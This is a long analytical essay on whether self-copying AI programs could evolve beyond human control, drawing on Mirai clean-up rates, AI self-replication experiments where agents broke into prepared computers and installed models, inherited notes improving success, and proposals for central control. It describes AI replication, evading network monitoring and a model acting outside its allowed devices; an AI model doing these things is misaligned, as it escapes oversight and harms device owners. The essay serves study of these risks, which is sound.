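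Çetin and colleagues measured how fast Mirai infections disappear. They worked with a European Internet provider that has several million customers, and randomly divided 123 of those with infected devices into three groups. The provider quarantined 40 of them, which blocked nearly everything except a few dozen websites and showed them a page explaining how to clean up the infection. Another 40 received the same advice by email, and 43 received no notice for 14 days. The researchers also followed 62 of the provider's business customers with infected devices, who received no notice either.

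With quarantine, 8% of infections remained after 14 days, so the removal rate is *r* = −ln(0.08)/14, or about 0.18 per day.

| Group | Infections gone after 14 days | Removal rate per day | Each copy must make another within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 92% | 0.18 | 5.5 days |
| Email only | 77% | 0.10 | 9.5 days |
| No notice | 74% | 0.10 | 10.4 days |
| Business customers, no notice | 58% | 0.06 | 16 days |

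Suppose there are a thousand copies of a worm, and each makes 0.15 new copies per day. If every provider quarantined its infected customers, about 48 copies would remain after 100 days. If no provider notified its infected customers, the same worm would reach about 217,000 copies in that time, as long as it didn't run out of devices to infect.

Quarantine has to be common to have this effect. If providers that use it served only a tenth of infected devices, the average removal rate would be about 0.105 per day, and the same worm would keep spreading. Çetin and colleagues warn that providers have little incentive to adopt quarantine, since it costs them money and mostly protects other people.

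The constant rates are a simplification. At 0.18 per day, half of the infections in the quarantine group would disappear in about 92 hours, but the actual median was 26 hours. In the group that received no notice, the median was 66 hours, compared with a predicted 173. Most infections ended quickly, while a few lasted much longer. Those few can account for most of the time in which the worm can make copies. If ninety devices stay infected for one day each and ten for a hundred days each, the ten account for 92% of that time.

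It is also odd that so many infections disappeared when customers had received no notice. Çetin and colleagues think this is partly because people switch their devices off, which removes Mirai but leaves the device as vulnerable as before. In the laboratory, vulnerable devices were reinfected within minutes. Yet of 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined in an earlier stage of the study, only five showed signs of reinfection in the next five months. The researchers found no satisfactory explanation for this.

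A program that saved itself to permanent storage would survive being switched off, so it might well disappear more slowly than Mirai. The Mirai figures are therefore a rough guide for other software, but they help in judging the AI experiments, because most of these tested whether a system could make a copy at all, and few considered how soon somebody would remove it.

### Copying on request

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai claimed that AI systems running on freely available models from Meta and Alibaba had crossed a "red line" by copying themselves. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, an essay on the website LessWrong, accepts that the systems copied both their weights and the software that let them act, but says this fell short of METR's threshold for autonomous replication.

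The Fudan group reported a larger test in March 2025, in which 11 of 32 AI systems made a working copy of themselves without human help. One of the 11 used a model with only 14 billion parameters (the numbers in its weights), which is small enough to run on a good personal computer. However, the researchers had supplied the computers and given the systems access to the models' files. The copies were still on the researchers' machines, and the researchers could delete them. The result shows that many systems could do the copying, but not that any of them could obtain another computer or stay on it.

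The benchmark *RepliBench* (2025) covers these other steps. It divides autonomous replication into four abilities: obtaining resources such as money and computing power, getting hold of a model's weights, setting up a copy on another computer, and keeping that copy running for a long time. The researchers tested five leading models on 86 tasks in 20 families. They concluded that none of the models was a credible threat at the time, although the models could do many of the tasks and were improving rapidly.

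The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which developed the benchmark, says the tests took place in an isolated environment, with simulated payment services and cloud providers where possible. No model had to complete the whole process. The benchmark is therefore better at ruling out replication than at showing it can happen, because a model that can't do one of the necessary steps probably can't replicate, but a model that can do each step separately may still fail to do them all in a row.

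A fairly small improvement in a model's reliability at each step can make a large difference over a long series of steps. If a model gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time, it completes all ten in about 35% of attempts. At 99% per step, it completes all ten in about 90% of attempts. A model that detects its errors and tries again would do better than this calculation suggests.

### Breaking into prepared computers

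In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Palisade Research tested more of the sequence at once. An agent had to break into a computer the researchers had made vulnerable, then set up a working model there with a copy of its instructions and supporting software. The new copy could then attack another computer. According to Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026), the study was said to be the first known demonstration of autonomous AI self-replication.

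Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%. Among Alibaba's freely available Qwen models, one with 27 billion parameters succeeded in 33% of attempts and a larger one in between 6% and 19%. Live in the Future, a website that covered the study, describes the best result as a rise from 6% to 81% in a year. The researchers had prepared the target computers, so these rates don't measure how often the same agents would get into a well-defended computer.

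According to the website, a successful copy took about fifty minutes. At that speed, a copy could make almost 29 more in a day, far above the 0.18 copies a day it would need to outpace quarantine. Speed was therefore not the main obstacle in this experiment. A real population of such agents could spread only as long as it kept finding computers that were both vulnerable and powerful enough to run the model.

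Security experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* had a similar doubt. Moving hundreds of gigabytes across a company's network would probably attract attention if anyone was monitoring it. The objection is strongest for the largest models. At two bytes per parameter, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model takes up about 54 gigabytes, and developers can often compress such a model to a quarter of that. (The small text files that give an agent its character are much easier to copy, as *Personality self-replicators* notes.)

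*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, a June 2026 paper from a Toronto-led team, describes a design for a worm that uses AI agents. Unlike an ordinary worm, which can do only what its programmer anticipated, an agent can try to adapt to an unfamiliar computer. In his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quoted the paper's warning that "no single point of control can be taken offline" to interrupt the worm's spread.

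Conficker had already shown that a worm can survive the loss of its central control. Mirai also had no central switch that would remove every copy, but infections still disappeared one device at a time. The lack of a single point of control lowers *r* by making removal slower and more expensive, but it doesn't by itself make *b* greater than *r*.

### When the offspring is a different model

The 81% figure for Claude Opus 4.6 refers to installing a Qwen model, not to copying Opus itself. Opus runs on servers controlled by Anthropic and cloud companies, and it had no access to its own weights. The Qwen agents in the experiment did copy their own weights.

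The Qwen model that Opus installs doesn't inherit Opus's ability to make copies, so further copies are much less likely. Suppose Opus makes the first copy, with an 81% chance of success, and the Qwen model succeeds in 33% of attempts, like the best of the Qwen models Palisade tested. If each agent gets one attempt, the probability of a chain of three copies is 0.81 × 0.33 × 0.33, or about 9%. If every new copy were as able as Opus, it would be 53%.

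The instructions pass from one generation to the next. In evolutionary terms, they are a better candidate for the replicator than Opus, which is part of the machinery that copies them. Palisade tested whether the process could repeat, but didn't compare versions of the instructions over many generations.

Weights may not pass from parent to offspring, because an infected computer could download a model from a public website instead of from the computer that infected it. This would avoid sending a large file between victims, but each new copy would get whatever version the website offered. Improvements to the weights would come from developers, as improvements to Mirai came from programmers, unless the agents also trained models and passed on the results.

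### Anthropic's television boxes

On 12 October 2026, William Zhou and Daniel Freeman of Anthropic published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. They investigated whether a model could spread among cheap household devices, which are often poorly protected. They tested whether a useful model could run on such devices and, separately, whether an agent could set up models across a network.

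For the first part, the researchers bought fifteen Android television boxes for about $55 each and ran a 26-billion-parameter model across them. Each box held two of the model's layers, the successive stages in which it calculates its output, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026). Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text, often words or parts of words) per second, so a 400-token reply would take about 17 minutes.

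A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, also set up the software needed to run a model on eight of nine types of hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. The hardware ranged from small computing boards to data-centre servers. An ordinary worm would need code written in advance for each type, so this is good evidence that a model can adapt to different machines, though the researchers had given it access to them.

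The second part used eight simulated Android devices on rented servers. In four of five trials, the model GLM-5.2 set up a working copy of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on all eight devices. In the other trial, it did so on seven. GLM-5.2 itself ran on a separate server because it has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, which is too large for the devices. Llama 3.1 8B has about a hundredth as many parameters.

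The network therefore ended up with eight copies of a model that had not done the copying. No other freely available model the researchers tested could complete the sequence without help from GLM-5.2. Switching off the server that ran GLM-5.2 would have left the small models on the devices, but nothing in the results suggests that they could have kept spreading.

The researchers also deliberately left the devices open, so getting in was trivial. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that they call the results an upper bound on success in the real world. The simulated devices had no owners who might switch them off, and no Internet provider was looking for unusual traffic. Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* notes that the experiments did not demonstrate a rogue system spreading across real household devices.

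According to Anthropic, the smallest model that can reliably carry out the whole sequence is still too large for household devices to run. Better small models or more powerful devices would narrow that gap. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do the separate steps but struggled to complete the sequence.

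*A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes a home test of a small, one-billion-parameter model on a cheap computer with four gigabytes of memory. The model wrote about 13 tokens per second, which is fast enough to be useful, and passed six of eight simple checks. It also tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list of devices it was allowed to control. A four-billion-parameter version would not fit alongside the computer's normal work. The test used six prompts on one evening and did not involve replication, but a model that makes such mistakes would have trouble with a long series of steps.

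Anthropic projects that a model with about 30 billion parameters could reach the necessary level by the end of 2026, if small models keep improving at their historical rate. The projection relies on a general index of AI capability, which may not track a model's ability to set up copies on awkward hardware, so the date could be too early or too late. Even if the projection is right, the model would run very slowly on a television box.

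### Whether slow copying would be enough

Anthropic estimated from the measured speed that Qwen3.5-9B would need 28 to 51 hours to set itself up on new hardware, and the 26-billion-parameter model 71 to 150 hours, for an overall range of about 1.2 to 6.3 days. Most of that range is below the 5.5 days that the Mirai study implies for a network with quarantine, and all of it is below the ten days without notice. Copying at this speed could be fast enough if every attempt succeeded and each copy started on the next one immediately. NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* quotes the researchers as expecting a doubling time of days.

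A more skeptical article in Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 years of agents' working time, even at the fastest speed. New copies would share that work, so the spread would take far less time than the total suggests. If the number of infected devices doubled every three days, one would become two million in about nine weeks. Ordinary worms are still far faster, and can reach tens of thousands of vulnerable computers in minutes.

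A more serious problem is that a model spread across fifteen boxes, with no spare, stops working if any of them drops out. If the boxes were in fifteen different homes and infections were removed at the rate Mirai's disappeared when owners weren't notified, the first box would drop out after about 17 hours on average. With quarantine, it would take about nine hours. Setting up another copy would take the model at least 71 hours, much longer than either. A replicator could keep the same layers on several boxes, but it would then need more boxes for each working model and would have to coordinate them over slower connections than those in Anthropic's test.

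The computing power involved is also modest. Anthropic compared its hypothetical fleet with Kimwolf, a network of more than two million infected devices, mostly Android television boxes. Two million boxes, working in groups of fifteen, could run about 133,000 copies of the model. The boxes' combined capacity would be about that of forty H100s, a type of AI chip used in data centres. A company can rent that many, so a fleet like this wouldn't make its owner a rival to an AI laboratory.

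A replicator doesn't need much computing power to persist, and not every infected device has to run a model. An ordinary program could do the routine copying and use a model only for unfamiliar devices. Such a combination, which Anthropic did not test, could spread nearly as fast as an ordinary worm while changing in ways its makers hadn't planned.

### Notes passed to the next copy

In the part of Anthropic's study closest to evolution, each copy left notes for its successors. With these inherited notes, a small model's success rate rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation, without any change to its weights.

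An improvement of this size could decide whether a population survives. Suppose each copy attempts to make another once every four days. At a success rate of 45%, it makes about 0.11 copies per day, and at 84% it makes 0.21. With a removal rate of 0.18 per day, the first population dies out and the second grows. Persistence and heredity could therefore reinforce each other, because a shrinking population may last long enough to accumulate the notes that let it grow. Real conditions would be harder than Anthropic's, however, so the copying rate could be too low for growth even with the notes.

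The rise in success doesn't show that natural selection was at work. If each generation records its mistakes and the next avoids them, success will rise even with only one copy per generation and no competition between versions. Gabora makes the same point about culture. To show selection, an experimenter could start several lines of copies with different notes and let them compete for a limited number of devices, without choosing which lines continue. If copies with certain notes left more descendants, and those descendants kept the notes, all three of Lewontin's conditions would hold.

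Where device owners and Internet providers are removing copies, selection might also favour notes about how to avoid their attention. Such notes would give no advantage in an experiment that ends with the researchers deleting everything.

### Outside a test

Nobody has confirmed a case of an AI model copying itself from one computer to another outside a test. "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator," Anthropic researchers wrote, as quoted by NDTV, though they added that agents are getting better at the separate steps. A set of methods, rather than new copies of the model, spread among the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

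The lack of a confirmed case is fairly good evidence that such copies are not common. A large population would have to move big files or keep many devices communicating, and both leave traces that network operators can see. The lack of a confirmed case is weaker evidence against a small population. Researchers can count Mirai infections because each copy contacts addresses at random, including unused ones that researchers monitor. An agent that chose its targets more carefully might never contact one of those addresses.

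## Dependence on human power, hardware and repair

An agent that hid successfully on household devices would still need people to run the power stations, make the devices and their chips, and replace worn-out parts. This dependence is the most obvious objection to the idea that temes could escape, and Blackmore accepts that it exists.

However fast a computer worm spreads, it only copies itself onto existing machines and doesn't make new ones. In 2015 Blackmore described the next replicator as taking over digital machinery "that we are so rapidly building", so people still build the hardware. If they stopped, and a fifth of existing computers failed every year, about 11% would be left after ten years and 1% after twenty. A worm that had infected all of them would decline at the same rate. Most of its copies would stop running much sooner if nobody ran the power stations.

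To do without people, temes would need machines that can make more machines.

### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

Gabora's distinction between reading a code and copying it comes from a design that von Neumann worked out in the late 1940s. According to a common argument, no machine could build another like itself. The machine would need a description of itself, but that description would be part of the machine, so the description would have to include a description of itself, and so on without end.

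Von Neumann's design avoids this problem. It has four parts:

- The constructor reads a description of a machine and builds that machine out of the parts around it.
- The copier duplicates a description without following the instructions in it.
- The controller runs the constructor and the copier in the right order.
- The description covers the constructor, the copier and the controller, but not itself.

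The controller gives the description to the constructor, which builds a new constructor, copier and controller. The new machine now lacks only a description, so the controller has the copier duplicate the original, puts the duplicate into the new machine and switches the machine on. The offspring can repeat the process. The parent uses the description twice, first as instructions and then as something to copy. The description doesn't need to describe itself, because the copier supplies the one part the constructor can't build from it.

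This arrangement also allows evolution. Suppose the description includes a device that isn't needed for reproduction, such as a wheel. If the copier makes an error in the instructions for the wheel, the offspring will build its own offspring with the altered wheel. An error in the instructions for the constructor would usually leave descendants unable to reproduce.

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes a physical self-replicating machine that von Neumann imagined. The machine moves through a "sea" of spare parts. It picks up a part, checks whether it is the one specified on its memory tape, and throws it back if not. When it has found and joined all the parts, it copies its tape onto the new machine's blank one.

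This version is weak because the sea provides exactly the right parts, ready-made. Von Neumann knew that complicated enough parts would make the problem trivial. The 1982 NASA volume gives the example of a robot that "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into an otherwise finished robot. A computer worm is much like that robot, since the computer it infects is already built and running and lacks only the worm's file.

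### How much of itself a factory can make

The automated Moon factory that Benzon thought would be full of temes came from the same NASA study, held in the summer of 1980. The team wanted to know whether a factory could make copies of itself from lunar soil. Engineers call this the problem of closure, and they often express closure as the share of a system's parts that it can make itself.

Freitas and Zachary (1981), reporting work from the study, distinguish closure of matter, energy and information. A factory could make all its own parts and power itself from sunlight, but still lack closure of information if people on Earth had to direct the work. The factory also has to make enough of each part, fast enough.

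In Freitas and Zachary's design, a spacecraft lands a 100-ton "seed" on the Moon. Robots level the ground, melt soil into paving slabs and dig up more soil. A chemical plant extracts useful elements, workshops turn these into parts, and other robots assemble the parts under a roof of solar cells. The seed is meant to make 100 tons of its own components per year. If it took a year to set up and then doubled annually, there would be 512 seeds after ten years. Freitas and Zachary warn that their numbers are crude.

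The seed's description would be easy to copy. It would take up an estimated 272 billion bits, or about 34 gigabytes, which is less than the 54-gigabyte Qwen model that agents copied in Palisade's experiment. A connection carrying a billion bits per second could transmit it in under five minutes, whereas the factory would need a year to build what it described.

It is much harder to make every component, because each machine added to fill a gap has parts of its own, which may require further machines. Suppose the design starts with *P* parts, and making each part adds *l* new parts to the design on average. The total is

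*P*(1 + *l* + *l*² + …) = *P*/(1 − *l*)

as long as *l* is less than 1. A design that starts with 1,000 parts ends up with 2,000 if *l* is 0.5, and with 10,000 if *l* is 0.9. If *l* is 1 or more, the list never ends and closure is impossible. Freitas and Zachary point out that the world's industrial economy does make all of its own machines, so closure is possible on that scale. But that economy includes people, and nobody knew how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

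Earlier studies of manufacturing in space without replication had concluded that 90–96% closure was attainable. The rest consisted of "vitamin parts", which are light but hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. The NASA design included an electronics workshop, but Freitas and Zachary thought Earth could supply a few per cent of the factory's mass if necessary.

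A factory with 96% closure would still need four tons of "vitamin" parts from Earth for every 100-ton copy. Growing from one seed factory to 512 would take 2,044 tons of imports, about half of them in the final year. The need for imports would grow as fast as the number of factories, and the factories would stop multiplying if the shipments stopped. For temes, the vitamin parts include the chips they run on.

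Real machines are a long way from even partial independence. By 1981 simple devices could replicate in highly specialised surroundings, and the Japanese company Fujitsu Fanuc had announced a plant where robots would make other robots, supervised by about 100 staff. Hobbyists have since built 3D printers that print many of their own plastic parts, but people have to supply the motors and electronics and assemble the printer. By 2026 nobody had demonstrated a machine or factory that could build a complete copy of itself from raw materials without human help. Chip factories are highly automated, but people still maintain them and build the equipment inside them.

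### Dependence is not obedience

All of this suggests that temes could not outlast human industry any time soon, but they might not do what people want in the meantime. A virus can't reproduce without a cell's machinery, but the cell doesn't control it. The rabies virus, which Müller and his co-authors use as a warning about manipulation, even changes the behaviour of the animals it depends on.

Transmissible cancers may be a better comparison for software, because they start out as part of the host. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes examples in dogs, Tasmanian devils and several kinds of shellfish. Their tumour cells escaped the body's normal controls, now pass from one animal to another, and have become lasting lineages that accumulate mutations and undergo natural selection. These lineages depend entirely on animals of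 the kind that produced them but still harm those animals.

A parasite's dependence on its host doesn't always let the host control it. If everyone switched off the electricity, nearly all temes would stop, but so would hospitals and water pumps. People would need a way to cut off one program while leaving everything else running, and they would have to find it first.

Selection would do little to limit the damage temes do to the infrastructure they depend on. A parasite that kills its host too quickly may have less time to spread, but restraint evolves when there are many hosts, so that a milder strain can do well in one while a deadlier strain destroys another. Temes would mostly share the same power grids and chip factories. A program that wasted enough electricity to bring down a grid would also stop its more efficient rivals on that grid.

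### People as mitochondria

Blackmore suggests that people may end up supplying temes with energy, as mitochondria do for cells. This goes beyond the claim that temes are parasites, because mitochondria are an essential part of the cells that absorbed them. But Blackmore also lists self-maintaining power stations among the things temes would need to survive without people. If engineers built such power stations, temes would no longer need people even for energy, so her comparison fits only a future in which temes still depend on people.

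People and data centres also don't reproduce together the way cells and their mitochondria do. Rainey has tried to work out what would have to change. He studies transitions in individuality, in which things that used to reproduce separately become parts of a larger individual. The larger individuals must themselves form a population that meets Lewontin's conditions.

In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) argues that a person and an AI device could meet these conditions together. The devices would differ because they learn from their owners. He imagines a law requiring everyone to have a device and parents to have the contents of theirs copied to their children's. The pairs of person and device that did best would then leave more pairs like themselves. At first the device would depend on the person much more than the reverse, but Rainey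 expects selection to make the dependence mutual.

An experiment in the paper shows how such an outside rule can work. Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell mixed two strains of bacteria, identical except that one glowed green and the other red, in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they discarded half the wells and started two new ones with samples from each of the others. When they chose which wells to keep at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over completely after 35 rounds. When they kept the yellowest wells, which had the most even mixtures, both strains survived. A rule about which pairs reproduce can therefore outweigh competition between the partners. The experiment does not show that the partners came to depend on each other, though Rainey expects them to if selection continues, and mathematical models support his prediction.

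Rainey calls such transitions between people and AI "imminently realizable". A government could perhaps introduce the rule quickly, but the evolution would be slow. If people with a certain kind of device had 10% more children than everyone else, and the two groups started out equal in number, they would outnumber the others by about 2.6 to 1 after ten generations, or roughly 250 years. AI companies replace their models far more often, and an update sent to every device at once could erase most of the differences that children had inherited. Rainey says that people and their microbes would evolve as units if babies got their microbes only from their mothers and no others arrived later. A device that downloads updates would not meet a comparable standard.

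In his 2026 paper, Rainey distinguishes three routes to a combined individual. The first, which he calls "persistence without descent", describes today's AI. Companies retrain and update their systems, and the systems may change which people do well, but no combination of a person and an AI system has offspring. On the second route, AI systems reproduce independently and then form partnerships with people, as two kinds of microbe once did to produce the complex cell. The third route is the inherited device, which Rainey considers the clearest candidate.

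He also suggests a version involving businesses, which could happen much faster because it doesn't have to wait for children to be born. Companies compete but don't ordinarily reproduce. But if an AI system held a company's routines and accumulated knowledge, somebody could copy the system to a new site and recruit new staff there. Businesses that produced more offshoots would spread, and might keep the employees who complied best with the system. This is the most plausible of his scenarios, but he describes the whole analysis as speculative. Supporting it would require evidence that offshoots inherit differences that affect how many offshoots they produce.

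Like Blackmore, Rainey compares people to mitochondria. One of the microbes that formed the complex cell gave rise to its nucleus, which took control, while the other became the mitochondrion and lost most of its genes. He warns that people could end up in the mitochondrion's position even though they created AI. But he thinks this could happen only after selection had begun to act on people and AI as a unit. Blackmore does not include this condition in her argument, and no existing arrangement between people and AI meets it.

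### Electricity as a test of Blackmore's forecast

In 2010, Blackmore predicted that temes would use more and more energy and resources while people became less and less significant. She also suggested that the planet's ecological troubles might be an inevitable result of the arrival of temes, and not primarily our fault.

She was right that computing would use more energy. Data centres used an estimated 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 and 485 in 2025, a rise of about 17%. At that rate, their consumption would double in about four and a half years. But data centres still use less than 2% of the world's electricity, so computing is a poor explanation for ecological troubles in general.

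Human demand is enough to explain the rise in data centres' electricity use. Companies build data centres because they expect customers to pay for AI, video and online storage, and the companies pay for the electricity. The world also uses more electricity for air conditioning than it used to, and that isn't evidence of a new replicator either.

Blackmore could reply that human demand is how temes get their energy, since she says people provide it willingly. But then any increase in demand would fit her theory, and the electricity figures couldn't distinguish her theory from the ordinary explanation. Better evidence would be computing that kept expanding after its owners stopped wanting it.

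Total electricity use by data centres is also too crude a measure to reveal escaped temes. Suppose a program took control of two million television boxes, as in Anthropic's hypothetical fleet, and each used five watts around the clock. Together they would use about 0.09 terawatt-hours a year, while data-centre consumption rose by 70 terawatt-hours in 2025 alone. To test Blackmore's forecast, researchers would need to know how much processing power goes to temes alone, a question she raised in 2010.

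## Whether a new replicator would be beyond human control

The amount of processing power temes use would not show whether people can control them. Data centres use a great deal of electricity, and their owners can still switch them off. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues note in *Reframing AI loss of control* (2026) that academics, AI companies and governments now often discuss the risk of losing control of AI. However, "control" can mean several things.

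### Four meanings of control

- **Deletion** is the ability to destroy a particular copy once somebody has found it.
- **Eradication** is the ability to remove every copy, including those nobody has found yet.
- **Steering** is the ability to influence which variants become more common.
- **Intent** means that people meant the outcome to happen.

People can have one kind of control without the others. A technician can delete a virus from a laptop with no hope of eradicating it. A cook who starts a fire by accident may still be able to put it out.

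Blackmore tends to treat whether people designed something and whether they can control it as one question. In her 2010 essay, she writes that people like to think of themselves as the "designers, creators and controllers" of the digital world, when really they are stepping stones. But people can control things they didn't design, as engineers do when they dam rivers.

### Inside the process

Blackmore argues that people can't control temes because nobody can gain control over a vast dynamic process from the inside. She adds that the "mindless evolutionary algorithm" drives design and creativity. Yet people inside a process can often change it. The doctors who fought smallpox could have caught it themselves. The judges and lawmakers who ended the European witch trials came from the same culture as the persecutors. In 1735 Britain's Parliament abolished the crime of witchcraft, so courts could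 no longer execute anyone for it, even though many people still believed in witches.

A better version of her argument is that selection also acts on whoever is trying to take control. A cautious company that loses its customers to a reckless one may not survive to control anything. A reader of the LessWrong essay *Deconfusing AI and evolution* guesses that if technology never became more powerful than today's, cultures devoted to maximum reproduction would dominate human society within a few thousand generations, even though people now don't want that. But the same reader expects superintelligent AI systems to make so few errors, and to face such weak selection, that the effect might never become measurable. Both predictions are guesses, but they suggest that control depends on how well the controller can limit variation and selection, which it could do even while subject to selection itself.

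William Benzon was optimistic for the more practical reason that people built digital technology deliberately and so understand it better than biology or culture. He expected them to understand temes fairly quickly too. Blackmore replied that temes are a part of the technology that people understand very poorly, because machines handle the information and perhaps no human ever sees it. She has a point, since engineers can't control something they haven't noticed, but better monitoring could help them notice temes.

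### The record with genes and memes

People have tried to control many things that copy themselves or that other people copy, with mixed results:

| Case | Deletion | Eradication | Steering | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | Isolation could stop a patient infecting others | Yes, except for laboratory samples | Not needed | No |
| Maize | Yes | Nobody has tried | Yes | Partly |
| Antibiotic-resistant bacteria | Usually, with another drug or a disinfectant | No | Partly, by using fewer antibiotics | No |
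| Cane toads in Australia | Yes | No | Hardly | People intended the release but not the spread |
| Pirated songs | Yes | No | Partly, by selling convenient streaming | Not by the record companies |

Smallpox infected only people, it caused an easily recognised rash, and survivors did not carry the virus. Health workers could therefore find patients and vaccinate the people around them. Suppose each case would normally infect five others, and the workers prevent 90% of those infections. Each case then leads to half a case on average, and 1,000 cases fall to about one after ten rounds of infection. Now suppose 30% of cases show no symptoms, so the workers miss them and each still infects five people. The average rises to 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 5, or 1.85, and the disease spreads despite the campaign.

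The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. Boudry calls it the only infectious disease people have eradicated. That is true of human diseases, but rinderpest, a disease of cattle, was declared eradicated in 2011. Two laboratories, in the United States and Russia, still hold samples of the smallpox virus.

Resistant bacteria are much harder to find. About a third of people carry *Staphylococcus aureus* in their noses, usually without being ill, and some of them carry resistant strains. The bacteria can divide in about half an hour in good conditions. Millions of doctors, patients and farmers also decide separately whether to use antibiotics. Each of them gets the benefit of using the drugs, while other people suffer most of the harm from resistance.

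Cane toads are easy to find, but they breed quickly. In 1935 scientists released about a hundred in Queensland to eat beetles in the sugar cane. A female can lay thousands of eggs at a time, and the toads now occupy much of northern and eastern Australia. An invader is easier to eradicate on an island that newcomers rarely reach. Conservationists had cleared South Georgia, in the South Atlantic, of rats by 2018, for example.

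Pirated songs were hard to control mainly because so many people had copies. The file-sharing service Napster closed in 2001 after a court ruled against it, but the songs were already on millions of computers, and people moved to other services. The record companies never removed those copies, but demand for new pirated copies fell when many listeners later switched to legal streaming because it was easier.

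### Weights, agent files and worms

Published model weights resemble the pirated songs. Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded a model, and each has a 99.9% chance of deleting it on request. About ten copies would remain on average, and the chance that none remained would be about one in 22,000. If only two laboratories held the weights, the chance of removing both copies would be 99.8%. Copies on disconnected disks also can't be detected remotely. However, weights on a disk don't spread until somebody copies them, so developers can still influence which models people use by offering better ones.

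Many people profit when AI spreads. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, model an economy in which profit-seeking firms use AI to produce and promote more AI. Machines programmed to distort production in favour of machines can then displace efficient ones. Ely and Szentes examine how far competition between firms can prevent this, and they stress transparency. That makes sense, because a firm can't reject distorting machines it can't identify.

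The small text files that define an agent are easier to copy and hide than a model's weights. An escaped agent that pays for its server may look like any other customer. But if it runs on a company's model, the company can close its account, and might stop thousands of copies in a day if it can recognise them. The company loses this control if the agent can run on published weights.

Worms have been hard to eradicate, even though it is easy to delete one from a single device. Clean-up rates show that quarantining infected devices helps, but the devices have different owners, who may not notice anything wrong. A software update can prevent infection by closing the hole through which a worm enters, but manufacturers of cheap devices save money by not providing updates. Criminals also make money by renting out infected devices.

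### Replicators under control, and escapes without evolution

Something can be a replicator and still be under human control. Maize genes are replicators, and people control maize very well. The husk holds the kernels on the cob, so modern maize hardly spreads unless someone sows it. Farmers bred it for thousands of years without knowing what a gene was. The self-copying programs in Tierra evolved in ways Ray did not intend, but he could delete all of them by closing Tierra.

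People can also lose control they once had. Some weedy rice descends from cultivated rice that went feral. It drops its seeds before the harvest, which is a nuisance for farmers but helps the plant reproduce without them.

Something can also escape human control without evolving first. Conficker stayed on nearly a million computers without changing. Müller and colleagues accept that the self-copying seen in recent AI tests did not result from evolution, though they think it could lead to evolution later. The toads escaped control first and evolved later. Long after people had lost control of them, Australian biologists found that toads at the front of the invasion had longer legs than toads in areas colonised earlier. Longer-legged toads moved faster, so they reached new ground first and bred with one another there.

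Evolution is therefore a reason to act early, since a population that is already hard to remove may become harder to remove. But anyone who wants to know whether an AI system is under control should test that directly, not infer it from whether the system is a replicator.

### Complete central control

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose restricting replication, treating model variants as genetic material, and changing the selection pressures so that deception brings no advantage. According to The Brighter Side of News, they want human approval before an AI system deploys or hosts itself. They also want reviewers to check the origin of merged models and of adapters (small sets of numbers that modify a model, such as those made with LoRA). Their other proposals include licensing, staged releases, audits, routine tests for deception, and ways for people to override a system.

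The central demand in the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* is that reproduction stay under centralised human control, which "needs to be absolute and complete". It argues that incomplete control selects for whatever escapes it. *AI wetenschappers en evolutionaire biologen waarschuwen voor autonome evolutie van AI* (2026), a statement by the Flemish academy of sciences, KVAB, does not oppose all digital evolution. It says that evolution inside a well-defined sandbox is a useful way to find solutions people would not easily think of.

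Incomplete control can still work, though. Doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once because a bacterium that resists one drug will probably die from another. Suppose one bacterium in a hundred million resists each of two drugs, and the two kinds of resistance are independent. In an infection of a billion bacteria, about ten resist each drug, but the chance that even one resists both is about one in ten million. Similarly, an escaped agent might have to get past a cloud provider's identity checks, an Internet provider's quarantine and a computer's own security. None of these has to be perfect if they fail independently. But an agent that can plan might find one trick that defeats several of them, such as using a stolen identity.

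*Robot Evolution*, an earlier proposal for evolving robots, suggests that robots should reproduce only in a reproduction centre, where 3D printers and automated assembly lines would make the offspring. Staff could limit how many robots the centre made each day, test them before release, and halt evolution by shutting the centre down. This could work because robots need factories. Software would be harder to control this way because it needs only a computer, and people already own billions of them.

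A government could still require AI companies and large cloud providers to control what runs on their machines. It could not recall model weights that people have already downloaded, so the rule would mostly affect future models and the data centres where the largest ones run. As small models improve, the rule would cover a smaller share of the capable models.

Requiring human approval for each copy would also be expensive. Companies start and stop copies of their agents automatically as demand changes. If a company started 100,000 copies a day and a person spent one minute approving each, the company would need about 208 people working eight-hour days. A more practical rule would require human approval for each new variant and let software start identical copies, as long as the owner can stop them all.

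Central control would give whoever held it a lot of power. An authority that decides which AI systems may reproduce also decides who can have them, and it could favour large companies, censor uses it disliked or keep the best systems for itself. If everyone had to use the few approved models, a flaw in one could affect a large part of the economy at once. Several regulators checking one another would reduce these dangers, but then control would no longer be fully central. To justify central control, Müller and his co-authors would have to show that uncontrolled evolution is more dangerous, which their biological examples can't do.

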